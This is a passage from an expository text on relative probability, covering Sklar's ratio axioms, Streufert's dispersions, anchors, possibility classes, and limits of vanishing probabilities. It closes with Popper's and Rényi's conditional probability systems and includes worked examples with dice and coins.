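The economist Peter Streufert, whom Sklar does not cite, uses nearly the same axioms. In *Products of Representations Characterize the Products of Dispersions*, Streufert (2003) calls a table of the ratios between every two members of a finite set, such as the table for the die above, a "dispersion". Streufert also requires every outcome to have a ratio of 1 to itself. Streufert's version of composition does not use the value *. Instead, the product of 0 and ∞ is the whole range from 0 to ∞, and R(a, c) must lie in that range.

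For the edge and the corner, this has almost the same effect as matching, since any ratio from 0 to infinity is allowed. But a dispersion must contain one of these ratios, whereas Sklar's function can also leave the comparison undefined. In the terms used here, a dispersion is a totally comparable relative probability function.

Without *, Streufert can derive the inverse axiom from the other two. R(a, a) is 1, and composition requires 1 to be a possible value of R(a, b) × R(b, a). This can happen only if both ratios are positive numbers whose product is 1, or if one is 0 and the other infinite. Either way, each is the inverse of the other. The derivation fails in Sklar's system because of pairs such as 2 and *.

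Streufert also finds that dispersions are equivalent to two other ways of comparing outcomes of probability zero: Kohlberg and Reny's version and a system of conditional probabilities that the game theorist Roger Myerson published in 1986.

### From ratios to absolute probabilities

Suppose that a is twice as likely as b, and b three times as likely as c. By composition, R(a, c) must match 2 × 3, so it is 6. The inverse and identity axioms then give the rest of the table:

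| R(row, column) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Two judgements determine all nine entries. With n outcomes, n − 1 judgements are enough if they link all the outcomes together and no ratio is zero, infinite or undefined.

We can find the absolute probabilities from the column for c, which shows how likely each outcome is compared with c. Its entries are 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, and dividing each entry by the sum gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The column for a has entries 1, 1/2 and 1/6, which sum to 5/3, and dividing by that sum gives the same probabilities.

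Not every column works in every table. In the table for the die, the column for the edge contains an infinite entry, so dividing by its sum makes no sense. The column must belong to what Sklar calls an anchor, an outcome that is comparable with every other outcome and not infinitely less likely than any of them. If k is an anchor, every ratio R(x, k) is defined and finite, and the absolute probability of x is

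P(x) = R(x, k) / (the sum of R(y, k) over all outcomes y).

The sum is finite because it has finitely many finite terms, and it is at least 1 because one of those terms is R(k, k), which equals 1. The results are therefore non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Finite additivity follows because the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, so Sklar's axioms need no rule about addition.

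For the die, the only anchor is the face. Its column contains 1, 0 and 0, so these are the absolute probabilities.

All anchors give the same probabilities. If k and m are both anchors, R(k, m) and R(m, k) are finite and are reciprocals of each other, so neither is 0. By composition, R(x, m) = R(x, k) × R(k, m) for every outcome x. The column for m is therefore the column for k multiplied by the positive number R(k, m), and dividing each column by its sum cancels this factor.

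A totally comparable function always has an anchor. We can find one by starting with any outcome and moving to an infinitely more likely one for as long as one exists. We can never return to an outcome we have left, because composition would then make it infinitely more likely than itself. There are only finitely many outcomes, so the search must stop, and it stops at an anchor. Streufert (2006), in *Characterizing Consistency by Monomials and by Product Dispersions*, expresses this result by saying that every dispersion induces exactly one absolute distribution.

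A function with undefined ratios may have no anchor. If a and b are the only outcomes and R(a, b) = *, they are not comparable, and there is no reason to prefer one pair of absolute probabilities to another. But some of these functions do have an anchor. If a face is infinitely more likely than an edge or a corner, the face is an anchor even when R(edge, corner) = *.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's five-outcome order satisfies de Finetti's axioms, but no probabilities agree with it. This cannot happen with a relative probability function that has an anchor, because the formula above always gives probabilities that agree with the function.

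### From absolute probabilities to ratios

The conversion in the other direction always works. Given absolute probabilities, set R(a, a) = 1 for every outcome and R(a, b) = P(a)/P(b) for any two different outcomes, writing * for 0/0. If four outcomes a, b, c and d have probabilities of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, the result is:

| R(row, column) | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
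| b | 1/3 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | * |
| d | 0 | 0 | * | 1 |

Sklar proves that a table made in this way always satisfies the axioms. Identity holds by stipulation, and inverse holds because swapping two outcomes turns the fraction upside down. To check composition for any outcomes x, y and z, we compare R(x, z) with R(x, y) × R(y, z), and what happens depends on the middle outcome y:

- If P(y) is positive, it cancels, and the product is P(x)/P(z), as it should be. The only exception is when x and z both have probability zero. The product is then 0 × ∞ = *, and R(x, z) can have any value.
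- If P(y) is zero and y differs from both x and z, then R(x, y) is infinite or undefined, while R(y, z) is zero or undefined. The product is always *, so R(x, z) can again have any value.
- If P(y) is zero and y is the same outcome as x or z, one of the two factors is 1 and the other is R(x, z) itself. Sklar's proof skips this trivial case.

Converting absolute probabilities into ratios and back recovers the original probabilities. At least one outcome k has positive probability, and every such outcome is an anchor. The column for k contains the ratios P(x)/P(k), which add up to 1/P(k). Dividing each ratio by this sum gives P(x).

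Converting ratios to absolute probabilities and back can lose some of the ratios. The table for the die gave absolute probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. Converting these back into ratios gives 0/0 = * for both R(edge, corner) and R(corner, edge), where the original table had 2 and 1/2. The other entries are unchanged. In general, if k is an anchor, then P(x)/P(y) = R(x, k) × R(k, y), and composition makes R(x, y) equal to this product whenever the product has a value. The product lacks a value only when x and y both have probability zero.

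If every ratio is positive and finite, then every outcome is an anchor and has positive probability, so 0/0 never occurs. Converting ratios to probabilities and back, or probabilities to ratios and back, then returns the original values. Sklar's theorem is that the two theories coincide in this case, with one relative probability function for each absolute distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability. In Streufert's example, a player goes left, middle or right with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The ratios of these probabilities to that of left are 1, 2 and 3. They add up to 6, and dividing each by 6 gives the original probabilities.

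Absolute probabilities also leave nothing out when exactly one outcome has probability zero, because there is no other such outcome to compare it with. For functions with an anchor, the two theories can therefore differ only when at least two outcomes have probability zero.

### Heads in ten tosses

Ratios can be easier to calculate than absolute probabilities even when both contain the same information. Suppose someone tosses a coin n times, with the same probability p of heads each time, and the tosses are independent. The number of heads has what is called a binomial distribution. The absolute probability of k heads is

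P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the fraction counts the possible positions of the heads. Sklar defines the distribution by its ratios instead. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the ratio of j heads to k heads is

R(j, k) = (k! (n − k)!) / (j! (n − j)!) × (p / (1 − p))^(j − k).

The factor n! has cancelled, and the powers of p and 1 − p have combined into powers of the odds on heads.

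If we toss a coin with p = 0.6 ten times, the odds on heads for each toss are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Six heads are 5/6 × 1.5 = 1.25 times as likely as five, and seven are 4/7 × 1.5, or about 0.86, times as likely as six. This ratio between consecutive results keeps falling as the number of heads rises, so we can tell that six is the most likely result without calculating the probability of any result.

We can find the absolute probability of six heads by comparing each possible result with zero heads. The ratio of six heads to zero heads is 210 × 1.5^6, or about 2,392. The ratios for all eleven possible results, from no heads to ten, add up to 2.5^10, or about 9,537. The probability of six heads is therefore 2,392 / 9,537, or about 0.251. For five heads, the ratio to zero heads is about 1,914 and the probability is about 0.201.

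The sum, 9,537, is called a normalising constant because dividing the weights by it makes them add up to 1. It cancels when we divide one absolute probability by the other, so 0.251/0.201 gives the same 1.25 as before, apart from rounding. For coin tosses, the sum has a short formula. In problems with a huge number of outcomes and no such formula, the sum may be impractical to calculate, but we can still find the ratio of any two outcomes from their two weights.

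### What the axioms leave open

Suppose again that a face is infinitely more likely than an edge or a corner. The axioms then allow R(edge, corner) to be 2, 1/2, zero, infinity or *. Sklar writes that the ratios among such outcomes "could be anything". Comparing the edge and the corner through the face does not narrow this down, because composition then always gives 0 × ∞.

The axioms restrict how ratios combine. If an edge is twice as likely as a corner, and a corner is three times as likely as some further outcome of probability zero, then an edge must be six times as likely as that outcome. The axioms don't determine the 2 or the 3, just as Kolmogorov's axioms don't determine whether a coin is fair. We can test that by tossing the coin many times and counting the heads. But someone who gives an edge and a corner probability zero doesn't expect to see either, so the ratio between them needs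 other support, such as the shape of the die or a more detailed physical model that gives both outcomes small positive probabilities.

The choice matters if an event of probability zero happens. Streufert gives an example in which the middle option is five times as likely as the left one, and the right option is infinitely more likely than either. The absolute probabilities are 0 for left, 0 for middle and 1 for right. If we rule out the right option and divide the remaining ratios by their sum, left has probability 1/6 and middle has 5/6. A table with the ratio 1 in place of 5 would give the same absolute probabilities for the three options, but left and middle would each have probability 1/2 once right is ruled out.

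## When a ratio is undefined

When two outcomes b and c both have absolute probability zero, every number k satisfies P(b) = k × P(c), so the absolute probabilities are consistent with any ratio R(b, c). Myrvold makes the same point about the rule P(A and C) = P(A | C) × P(C). When P(C) is zero, P(A and C) is zero too, and the rule holds whatever P(A | C) is.

Setting 0/0 to 0 by convention breaks the inverse axiom, because the reverse ratio would also be 0 when it should be infinite. Setting it to 1 satisfies all three of Sklar's axioms but makes the results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. A die has twelve edges and eight corners. If we treat "edge" and "corner" as single outcomes, each with probability zero, the convention makes them equally likely. If we treat each edge and each corner as its own outcome, all twenty are equally likely, so the same die is 12/8 = 1.5 times as likely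 to balance on some edge as on some corner.

An outcome's ratio to itself is the exception, because Sklar's identity axiom sets it to 1. Hájek defends the corresponding rule for conditional probability, that any possible event has probability 1 given itself. Suppose a coin landed heads at noon. If the past is no longer a matter of chance, the chance at 12:01 that it landed tails is zero. The chance that it landed tails, given that it landed tails, should still be 1, but the ratio formula gives 0/0.

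### Undefined ratios and fair bets

Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, defines ratios by bets instead of by division. R(b, c) = k if k is the only number for which a person thinks it fair to receive £k if c occurs and pay £1 if b occurs. If b and c are the same outcome a, the person gains k − 1 pounds if a occurs and nothing otherwise. They might gain and could never lose if k is above 1, and the reverse is true if k is below 1, so only k = 1 is fair, even if P(a) is zero. If a is impossible, no money changes hands and every k is fair, so Bartha leaves the ratio of the impossible event to itself undefined.

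Two possible events of probability zero can still have a ratio under this definition. Bartha's example compares being on the moon a second from now with being on its dark side. Someone who gives both probability zero might reasonably judge the second about half as likely as the first. Judged only by expected gains, every k would be fair here, so the ratio of 1/2 requires preferences that distinguish between bets with equal expected gains. Bartha also allows that a person may have no ratio for this case.

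Bartha's ratios are never infinite. If a die's landing on an edge has probability zero and its landing on a face does not, R(edge, face) is 0, but R(face, edge) is undefined, because no prize for landing on an edge would make up for having to pay £1 if the die lands on a face. Sklar's inverse axiom doesn't allow a ratio to be defined in only one direction, so a star in Sklar's theory never stands for an infinite ratio.

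### When absolute probabilities give every ratio

A relative probability function is totally comparable if all of its ratios are defined. Sklar proves that an absolute distribution yields such a function exactly when at most one outcome has probability zero. The ratio of two different outcomes is undefined if both have probability zero and defined otherwise, so an undefined ratio requires at least two such outcomes.

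If m outcomes have probability zero, the m(m − 1)/2 pairs among them have no ratio. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and the coin can only land tails. The result "no heads" has probability 1 and the other ten possible numbers of heads have probability 0, so 45 of the 55 pairs of results have no ratio. Evidence can also make ratios undefined. Someone who learns that a fair die landed on an odd number gives 2, 4 and 6 probability zero, and the new absolute probabilities no longer show that those three were equally likely.

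### Possibility classes

Even if b is comparable with a, and a with c, b may not be comparable with c. With the die, comparing the edge and the corner through the face did not determine their ratio, which could be 2 or undefined. The same happens if b and c are each infinitely more likely than a, because composition then gives ∞ × 0. In all other cases, b is comparable with c. For example, if b is infinitely more likely than a, and a is twice as likely as c, then b is infinitely more likely than c.

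If R(b, a) and R(a, c) are both positive and finite, then so is R(b, c). The outcomes therefore fall into separate groups, called possibility classes, within which all ratios are positive and finite. In the earlier table for the die, the face forms one class and the edge and corner form another. If we start from the absolute probabilities 1, 0 and 0 instead, the edge and corner are not comparable, so each forms a class by itself.

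An outcome that is infinitely more likely than one member of a class is infinitely more likely than every member, because infinity times a positive number is still infinity. If an outcome is not comparable with one member, it is not comparable with any, since otherwise we could compose two known ratios to get the missing one. We can therefore rank one class above another when its outcomes are infinitely more likely. This ranking is a partial order, so it is transitive and has no cycles, but it may leave some pairs of classes unranked.

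If the function is totally comparable, all the classes form a single sequence from most to least likely. *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting* numbers the levels of such a sequence and calls them "zero-layers". Events with positive absolute probability are in layer 0, and the impossible event has layer infinity. The edge and corner of the die are in layer 1, while "a face or an edge" is in layer 0 because a face is. The layer of one event given another is the layer of both together minus the layer of the condition. A corner, given an edge or a corner, is in layer 1 − 1 = 0, so it has an ordinary positive probability once we rule out a face. Zero-layers have the same formal properties as the ranking functions that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn uses to represent beliefs and how they change.

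### A case with no anchor

Suppose a stranger is about to either toss a fair coin or roll a fair die, and you have no view at all about which. Heads and tails are equally likely, as are the six faces, but you can't compare the probability of heads with that of a six. The eight outcomes therefore form two possibility classes, neither above the other. No outcome is comparable with all the rest, so the function has no anchor.

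R(heads, six) should be undefined, but no absolute distribution can make it so. If the coin toss has probability w, heads has probability w/2 and a six has probability (1 − w)/6. R(heads, six) is then 3w/(1 − w), which is 3 if w = 1/2, 0 if w = 0 and infinite if w = 1. Setting w to 0 also gives every outcome of the coin probability zero, so those outcomes lose their ratios to one another, and setting w to 1 does the same to the outcomes of the die. More generally, absolute distributions can represent only functions that have an anchor.

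Adding an outcome that is infinitely less likely than each of the other eight would not help. It would be comparable with both heads and a six, but comparing heads with a six through it gives ∞ × 0, which is undefined.

### Ratios between events

When we compare events as well as outcomes, we can't require ratios to add in every case. The rule would be that R(A ∪ C, B) = R(A, B) + R(C, B) whenever A and C have no outcome in common. It fails when A, B and C are all the impossible event ∅. This event has no outcome in common with itself, and ∅ ∪ ∅ = ∅, so R(∅, ∅) would have to equal twice itself. The values 0, infinity and * all satisfy this, but the identity axiom requires R(∅, ∅) to be 1.

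Sklar instead compares both events with a single reference outcome k:

R(A, B) = (the sum of R(x, k) over all outcomes x in A) / (the sum of R(y, k) over all outcomes y in B).

To calculate R(A, B) this way, the reference outcome k should belong to A or B, be comparable with every outcome in them, and not be infinitely less likely than any of those outcomes. Every term is then finite, and the two sums can't both be zero because R(k, k) = 1 appears in at least one of them. If A is empty and B is not, the numerator has no terms, so R(A, B) is 0 and R(B, A) is infinite. If both are empty, there is no reference outcome, so R(∅, ∅) = 1 has to come from the identity axiom.

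Let b be an edge and c a corner, with b twice as likely as c. Using c as the reference outcome,

R({b}, {b, c}) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3.

Using b as the reference gives 1 / (1 + 1/2), which is also 2/3. A face cannot be the reference, because an edge and a corner are both infinitely less likely than a face, so the formula would give 0 / (0 + 0).

If b and c are not comparable, {b, c} has no suitable reference outcome. Using b anyway would make both sums in R({b, c}, {b, c}) equal to 1 + *, so the event's ratio to itself would be undefined instead of 1. Sklar's extension therefore excludes events that contain incomparable outcomes. {b} and {c} may then both be events when {b, c} is not, although Kolmogorov's first two axioms guarantee that the union of two events is an event. In the stranger's case, the extension excludes even the event that one of the eight outcomes occurs.

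We also lose some comparisons that seem safe. Whatever the ratio of c to b is, "b or c" must be at least as likely as b alone, because R({b, c}, {b}) would be 1 plus that ratio. A comparative probability order can include this judgement, but the star cannot represent it, because the star allows any ratio, including those below 1.

### No fact, no information or no meaningful question

An undefined ratio between an edge and a corner might mean that we lack the information to compare them, that no ratio exists, or that the comparison makes no sense without more detail.

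Sklar treats the star as a lack of information, and the composition axiom fits this reading. Comparing the edge with the corner by way of the face gives 0 × ∞ = *, but the axiom still allows R(edge, corner) = 2. If the star meant that no ratio existed, the result would rule out that value.

A theory that uses ranges of values makes the lack of information explicit. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), a believer's opinions give each gamble a lower and an upper value. If a condition has lower probability zero, the usual formula gives a gamble, conditional on it, a range from the smallest to the largest payoff that the condition allows. For example, if a gamble pays 1 on an edge and 0 on a corner, its range given that one of the two occurs is 0 to 1, so R(edge, corner) can be anything from 0 to infinity. The paper calls such a range "completely uninformative" about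 the believer's opinions. The believer may still have an opinion, because a fuller record of which gambles they find desirable can include preferences that the lower and upper values don't show.

Hájek distinguishes being open to every probability from having no probability at all. Someone with no definite judgement about a claim may accept any probability from 0 to 1 as a legitimate way to make their opinion precise. But if someone refuses to assign a probability, perhaps because they think the chance is undefined, any number would distort their view.

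The clearest examples of events with no probability come from mathematics. Hájek describes a set of points between 0 and 1 for which an infinite sequence of shifted copies, wrapped around at the ends, fills the interval without overlapping. A uniform distribution must give every copy the same probability. By countable additivity, these probabilities must add up to 1, but they add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive. Under these assumptions, the set therefore has no probability, known or unknown.

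Bartha's definition also allows a person's ratio to be undefined, since they may not regard any k as uniquely fair. Bartha applies this to a fair lottery over all the positive integers, where any two tickets are equally likely but a single ticket and the whole lottery are "probabilistically incommensurable".

Myrvold largely shares Kolmogorov's objection to conditioning on isolated events of probability zero, and comes closer to treating the question as incomplete. One can get an answer by adding a requirement, such as that the conditional probabilities share some symmetry of the original distribution, but the problem itself does not determine which requirement to add. Myrvold therefore asks anyone who uses such probabilities to state which pairs of events they cover and what their values are. Hájek holds instead that in many such cases the conditional probability already has a clear value.

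The systems of Kohlberg and Reny and of Streufert have no undefined values. Mečíř (2019) argues in *Foundations for conditional probability* that we lose no generality by working with such complete functions, because every coherent probability function extends to one that also covers conditions of probability zero.

For Sklar's functions on finitely many outcomes, an extension always exists. We can arrange the possibility classes in a single sequence that respects the existing ranking, then make every outcome infinitely more likely than those in lower classes. But the extension is usually not unique. For the stranger's coin and die, we could rank the coin's outcomes above the die's, or the reverse, or choose any positive finite ratio between heads and a six. Each choice adds an opinion you did not have about what the stranger will do.

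## What disappears when small probabilities shrink to zero

The die's landing on an edge and its landing on a corner had probability zero only because a modeller rounded two very small probabilities down. We can see what the rounding removes by giving both outcomes small positive probabilities and letting them shrink toward zero.

Let a, b and c again be a face, an edge and a corner. Sklar's example gives them the probabilities 1 − e, 2e/3 and e/3, where e is a small positive number. As e tends to 0, these probabilities tend to 1, 0 and 0. For every such e, b is twice as likely as c, so the limit of R(b, c) is 2. But the ratio of their limiting absolute probabilities is 0/0, which is undefined.

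Now let the probabilities be 1 − e − e², e and e². They also tend to 1, 0 and 0, but R(b, c) is e/e² = 1/e, which grows without bound.

| e | R(b, c) if b and c have 2e/3 and e/3 | R(b, c) if b and c have e and e² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1,000 |

With other formulas, the ratio can approach any limit from 0 to infinity, or have no limit. Suppose b and c have probabilities 2e/3 and e/3, and swap them each time we halve e. Then R(b, c) alternates between 2 and 1/2 forever, while the absolute probabilities still converge to 1, 0 and 0.

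### From a triangle to a hexagon

We can draw any absolute distribution on three outcomes as a point in an equilateral triangle with one vertex for each outcome. Inside the triangle, all three probabilities are positive. On a side, one is zero, and at a vertex, two are.

R(b, c) is constant along any straight line from vertex a to the opposite side. Sklar's probabilities move along such a line towards a as e shrinks. The probabilities with e and e² approach a along a curve that stays close to the side where c has probability zero. The limiting ratio depends on the direction of approach, but every direction ends at the same point of the triangle, a.

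To keep them apart, we can replace the vertex with a short side that has one point for each value of R(b, c), from 0 to infinity. Doing this at all three vertices turns the triangle into a hexagon, whose points correspond one to one with the totally comparable functions:

- Inside the hexagon, all three outcomes belong to one possibility class.
- On each of the three old sides, one outcome is infinitely less likely than the other two, which have a positive, finite ratio.
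- On each of the three new sides, one outcome is infinitely more likely than the other two, which have a positive, finite ratio.
- At the six vertices, each outcome is a class by itself. These are the six possible rankings of a, b and c.

Sklar's example ends on a new side, at the point where R(b, c) = 2. The example with e and e² ends at the vertex where a is infinitely more likely than b, and b is infinitely more likely than c.

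An exact version of this picture comes from the mathematician František Matúš. Matúš (2003), in *Conditional Probabilities and Permutahedron*, works with conditional probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1 when ratios become infinite. Let x be the probability of a given "a or b", y that of b given "b or c", and z that of c given "c or a". If we compare a with b, b with c, and c with a again, the three ratios have to multiply to 1. Written without any division, this becomes

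xyz = (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z).

If we treat x, y and z as coordinates, the solutions between 0 and 1 form a curved surface inside a cube. Its border, which Matúš describes as a "twisted hexagon", runs along six of the cube's twelve edges and misses two opposite vertices, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). At (1, 1, 1), a would be infinitely more likely than b, b than c, and c than a, which is a contradiction. At (0, 0, 0), the same cycle occurs in reverse.

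The limit of Sklar's example is the point (1, 2/3, 0). When x is 1 and z is 0, both sides of the equation are 0 for any y, so the equation restricts R(b, c) no more than the composition axiom did.

### Closure and compactness

Sklar proves that this works for any finite number of outcomes. If every ratio in a sequence of totally comparable functions has a limit, the limits also form a totally comparable function. The set of such functions is therefore closed. The reasoning goes as follows:

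1. Replace each ratio r by r/(1 + r), so that 0 stays 0, 1 becomes 1/2, 2 becomes 2/3 and infinity becomes 1. This gives "close to infinity" a meaning, since ratios of 100 and 1,000 become about 0.990 and 0.999, which approach 1.
2. The ratio of an outcome to itself is 1 at every stage, so its limit is 1. This is the identity axiom.
3. The rescaled values of R(a, b) and R(b, a) add up to 1 at every stage, so their limits do too. This is the inverse axiom.
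4. Small changes in two ratios make only a small change in their product, unless one ratio is near 0 and the other near infinity. If the limits of R(a, b) and R(b, c) have a defined product, R(a, c) must therefore tend to it. If the limits are 0 and infinity, their product is * and composition allows any limit for R(a, c).

Sklar argues in the other direction, showing that if a table of ratios breaks an axiom, every table close enough to it does too. In both versions, composition still holds because the axiom does not apply to 0 × ∞, the only place where multiplication is not continuous.

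After rescaling, all the entries lie between 0 and 1, so the set is bounded as well as closed. It is therefore compact by the Heine–Borel theorem, which means that any sequence of totally comparable functions has a subsequence that converges to a totally comparable function. For the ratio that alternates between 2 and 1/2, we can take every other stage, where the ratio is constant.

The triangle of absolute distributions is also closed and bounded, so compactness alone does not favour ratios, although Sklar presents closure as a significant argument for relative probability. The argument depends instead on whether the ratios change gradually from one point to the next. As e shrinks to zero, the distributions (1 − e, 2e/3, e/3) and (1 − e, e/3, 2e/3) come as close together in the triangle as we like, yet R(b, c) remains 2 for the first and 1/2 for the second. In the hexagon, they approach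 two different points.

The Soviet mathematicians Vorob'ev and Faddeev had found a way to remove such jumps decades earlier, in *Continuation of Conditional Probabilities* (1961). They proved that the distributions giving every outcome in a finite set a positive probability can be rearranged in space so that every conditional probability is uniformly continuous. This means that a single standard of closeness between distributions guarantees similar conditional probabilities everywhere in the space. Once its limit points are added, the rearranged set can be stretched into a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or their counterpart in another dimension.

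### Four or more outcomes

A table of ratios for n outcomes has n² entries, although n − 1 dimensions are enough for all the totally comparable functions. Sklar left finding a compact picture to future work, and expected the construction to become "increasingly unwieldy" for larger n without some simplifying trick.

Matúš had already found such a trick. Imagine a tournament with one player for each outcome, in which every two players meet once. The chance that player a beats player b is the probability of a given "a or b". Each player's score is their expected number of wins, which gives:

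| Relative probabilities | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit of Sklar's example | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Limit of the example with e and e² | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Matúš proves that the scores determine all the ratios and that the correspondence is continuous in both directions. The possible scores fill a permutohedron, the smallest convex shape that contains every rearrangement of the numbers 0, 1, ..., n − 1. *A Pleasant Homeomorphism for Conditional Probability Systems* also identifies this shape as the space of conditional probabilities on n states. For three outcomes, the shape is a regular hexagon whose vertices are the six rearrangements of 0, 1 and 2.

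For four outcomes, the absolute distributions fill a tetrahedron, and the permutohedron is a solid with 24 vertices, eight hexagonal faces and six square ones. The distribution 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 from the earlier table lies on an edge of the tetrahedron. A point's position on that edge determines R(a, b) but not R(c, d). In the permutohedron the edge becomes a square, with one direction for each ratio. Each vertex of the tetrahedron, where a single outcome has probability 1, becomes a hexagon containing all the possible ratios among the other three outcomes. The remaining four hexagons come from the tetrahedron's faces. In general, each way of sorting the outcomes into a sequence of possibility classes has its own part of the permutohedron.

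The economist Andrew McLennan reached a related result through game theory. *The space of conditional systems is a ball* (1989) studies conditional systems, which carry the same information as totally comparable functions when there are finitely many outcomes. In topology, a ball is any shape that can be stretched into a round ball without tearing or gluing, so a triangle, a hexagon and a round disc are all two-dimensional balls. McLennan's result therefore agrees with those of Matúš and of Vorob'ev and Faddeev.

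A ball is useful because any continuous map from it to itself leaves at least one point where it was, and many arguments about equilibria in games look for such a fixed point. But a particular argument may not need the space to be a ball. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, point out that McLennan's space includes ratios between combinations of strategies that no player has to compare. They keep only the ratios that are relevant to some decision and prove that the resulting space has a weaker property, which is enough for their purpose.

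A person might also know the conditional probabilities for only some conditions. The equation for x, y and z links three conditional probabilities. If we drop the condition "c or a", x and y can take any values from 0 to 1, so the possibilities fill a square instead of a twisted hexagon. Morton (2013), in *Relations among conditional probabilities*, treats the problem for any set of conditions. The main result is a Gröbner basis, a list of polynomial equations that can be used to test mechanically whether any other equation follows from them. Morton also relates these systems to generalised permutohedra.

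### Every complete table is a limit

For any totally comparable function on a finite set, including those on the boundary of the hexagon, we can build strictly positive probability distributions that converge to it.

The possibility classes form a single sequence, from most to least likely. We choose a small positive number e and give the top class the weight 1, the next class e, the next e², and so on. We then pick a reference outcome k in each class. The weight of each outcome x in that class is the class's weight times R(x, k). We divide the outcomes' weights by their sum to get absolute probabilities.

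Suppose a is infinitely more likely than b and c, b is twice as likely as c, and both b and c are infinitely more likely than a fourth outcome, d. The weights of a, b, c and d are then 1, 2e, e and e². With e = 0.01, they add up to 1.0301, and the probabilities are about 0.9708, 0.0194, 0.0097 and 0.0001. R(b, c) is exactly 2 for every positive value of e. R(a, b) is 1/(2e) and R(c, d) is 1/e, which are 50 and 100 when e = 0.01, and both tend to infinity as e shrinks to zero.

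In this construction, the ratio between two outcomes of probability zero is the ordinary ratio they have in a series of models where both are possible. The construction doesn't determine which series of models is right for a real die.

### What the limiting ratios leave out

The powers of e in this construction were chosen for convenience. If d had the weight e³ instead of e², R(c, d) would be 1/e² instead of 1/e, and would still tend to infinity. The limiting table has the same entries in both cases, so it doesn't show how fast the probability of d shrinks.

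The lost speed can matter as soon as we consider two trials. Suppose someone throws the die twice, and the throws are independent. We want to compare "an edge both times" with "a face, then a corner". Let b have probability e on each throw. The probability of "b, then b" is e², and the probability of "a, then c" is close to the probability of c on one throw, because a is almost certain. The answer depends on how fast c shrinks:

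| Probability of c on one throw | Limit of R("b, then b", "a, then c") |
|---|---|
| e^1.5 | 0 |
| e² | 1 |
| e³ | ∞ |

In all three rows, the limiting ratios for a single throw are the same, with a infinitely more likely than b and b infinitely more likely than c. To get the answer from those ratios, we have to multiply R(b, a) by R(b, c), which gives 0 × ∞ = *.

This is one reason independence is hard to define for relative probabilities. Kohlberg and Reny define weak independence using only the relative probabilities, while their strong independence also requires that ordinary probabilities approximate them in a suitable way. Their main theorem is that strong independence is equivalent to weak independence combined with a condition called exchangeability. The difference matters in game theory, where equilibrium concepts often rely on players making small, independent mistakes.

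Taking the limit can also erase a strict comparison. If b has probability e + e² and c has probability e, then b is more likely than c for every positive e. But R(b, c) is 1 + e, which tends to 1 as e shrinks to zero, so b and c are equally likely in the limiting table. A comparative probability order taken from any one of the positive distributions would still rank b above c.

A lexicographic system can preserve this comparison. It is an ordered list of distributions in which later ones matter only for breaking ties left by earlier ones. Here the first distribution would give all the probability to a, the second would divide it equally between b and c, and the third would give it all to b. Govindan and Wilson expect such lists to help extend their theory to all finite games, for which conditional probability systems seem inadequate. But the lists are mathematically harder to handle, because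 one has to decide whether they can be infinitely long and what it means for two of them to be close. Even this list wouldn't distinguish e² from e³ in the example with two throws, though treating e as an infinitesimal instead of taking a limit could.

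## Conditional probability as the starting point

The best-known way to compare outcomes of probability zero is to take conditional probability as basic, so that P(A | B) can be defined even when B has absolute probability zero. The philosopher Karl Popper gave axioms for this kind of conditional probability in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959).

### Popper's axioms and the multiplication rule

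Popper avoided all concepts from logic and set theory, which makes the original axioms hard to read. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, puts them in a more modern form. If events are sets of outcomes and E is the set of all outcomes, there are three rules:

- Distribution: for each event B, either the numbers P(A | B) form an ordinary finitely additive probability with P(B | B) = 1, or P(A | B) = 1 for every event A.
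- Multiplication: P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).
- Positivity: if P(B | E) is positive, the numbers P(A | B) form an ordinary probability.

The absolute probability of A is P(A | E). The odd alternative in the first rule, where everything has probability 1, always applies when B is the impossible event ∅, because P(∅ | ∅) = 1 and every ordinary probability gives ∅ the value 0. Popper's axioms also allow it when B is a possible event of probability zero. The logician Hugues Leblanc defended this by asking whether a statement that is not a contradiction might still be so unbelievable that anyone who believed it would believe anything. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's axioms of 1940 allow the odd alternative only when B is ∅.

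If C is E, the multiplication rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). Dividing by P(B) gives Kolmogorov's ratio formula whenever P(B) is positive. This instance of the rule does not determine P(A | B) when P(B) is zero, but the general rule still constrains conditional probabilities when C has probability zero. Suppose a thrown die could land on an edge, land on a corner or crack in two, each with probability zero. If "edge or corner" has probability 3/4 given that one of the three happens, and an edge has probability 2/3 given "edge or corner", then an edge must have probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 given that one of the three happens. The composition axiom constrains ratios in the same way.

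### Rényi's conditions and infinite totals

Alfréd Rényi had published a similar system in 1955, and Popper acknowledged its influence. In Rényi's system the modeller chooses which events can serve as conditions. For each chosen event B, P(A | B) is an ordinary, countably additive probability with P(B | B) = 1, and the multiplication rule links these probabilities. For any other event B, P(A | B) is undefined.

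Since E need not be among the conditions, the total can be infinite. Suppose we measure each stretch of the number line by its length. The probability that a number lies between 0 and 1, given that it lies between 0 and 3, is then 1/3, and any other condition of positive, finite length works the same way. The whole line can't be a condition because its length is infinite. Bayesian statisticians call such a measure an improper prior when they use it to represent their opinion about a quantity before seeing data. It gives a ratio for any two stretches of positive, finite length, but we can't turn those ratios into absolute probabilities that add up to 1.

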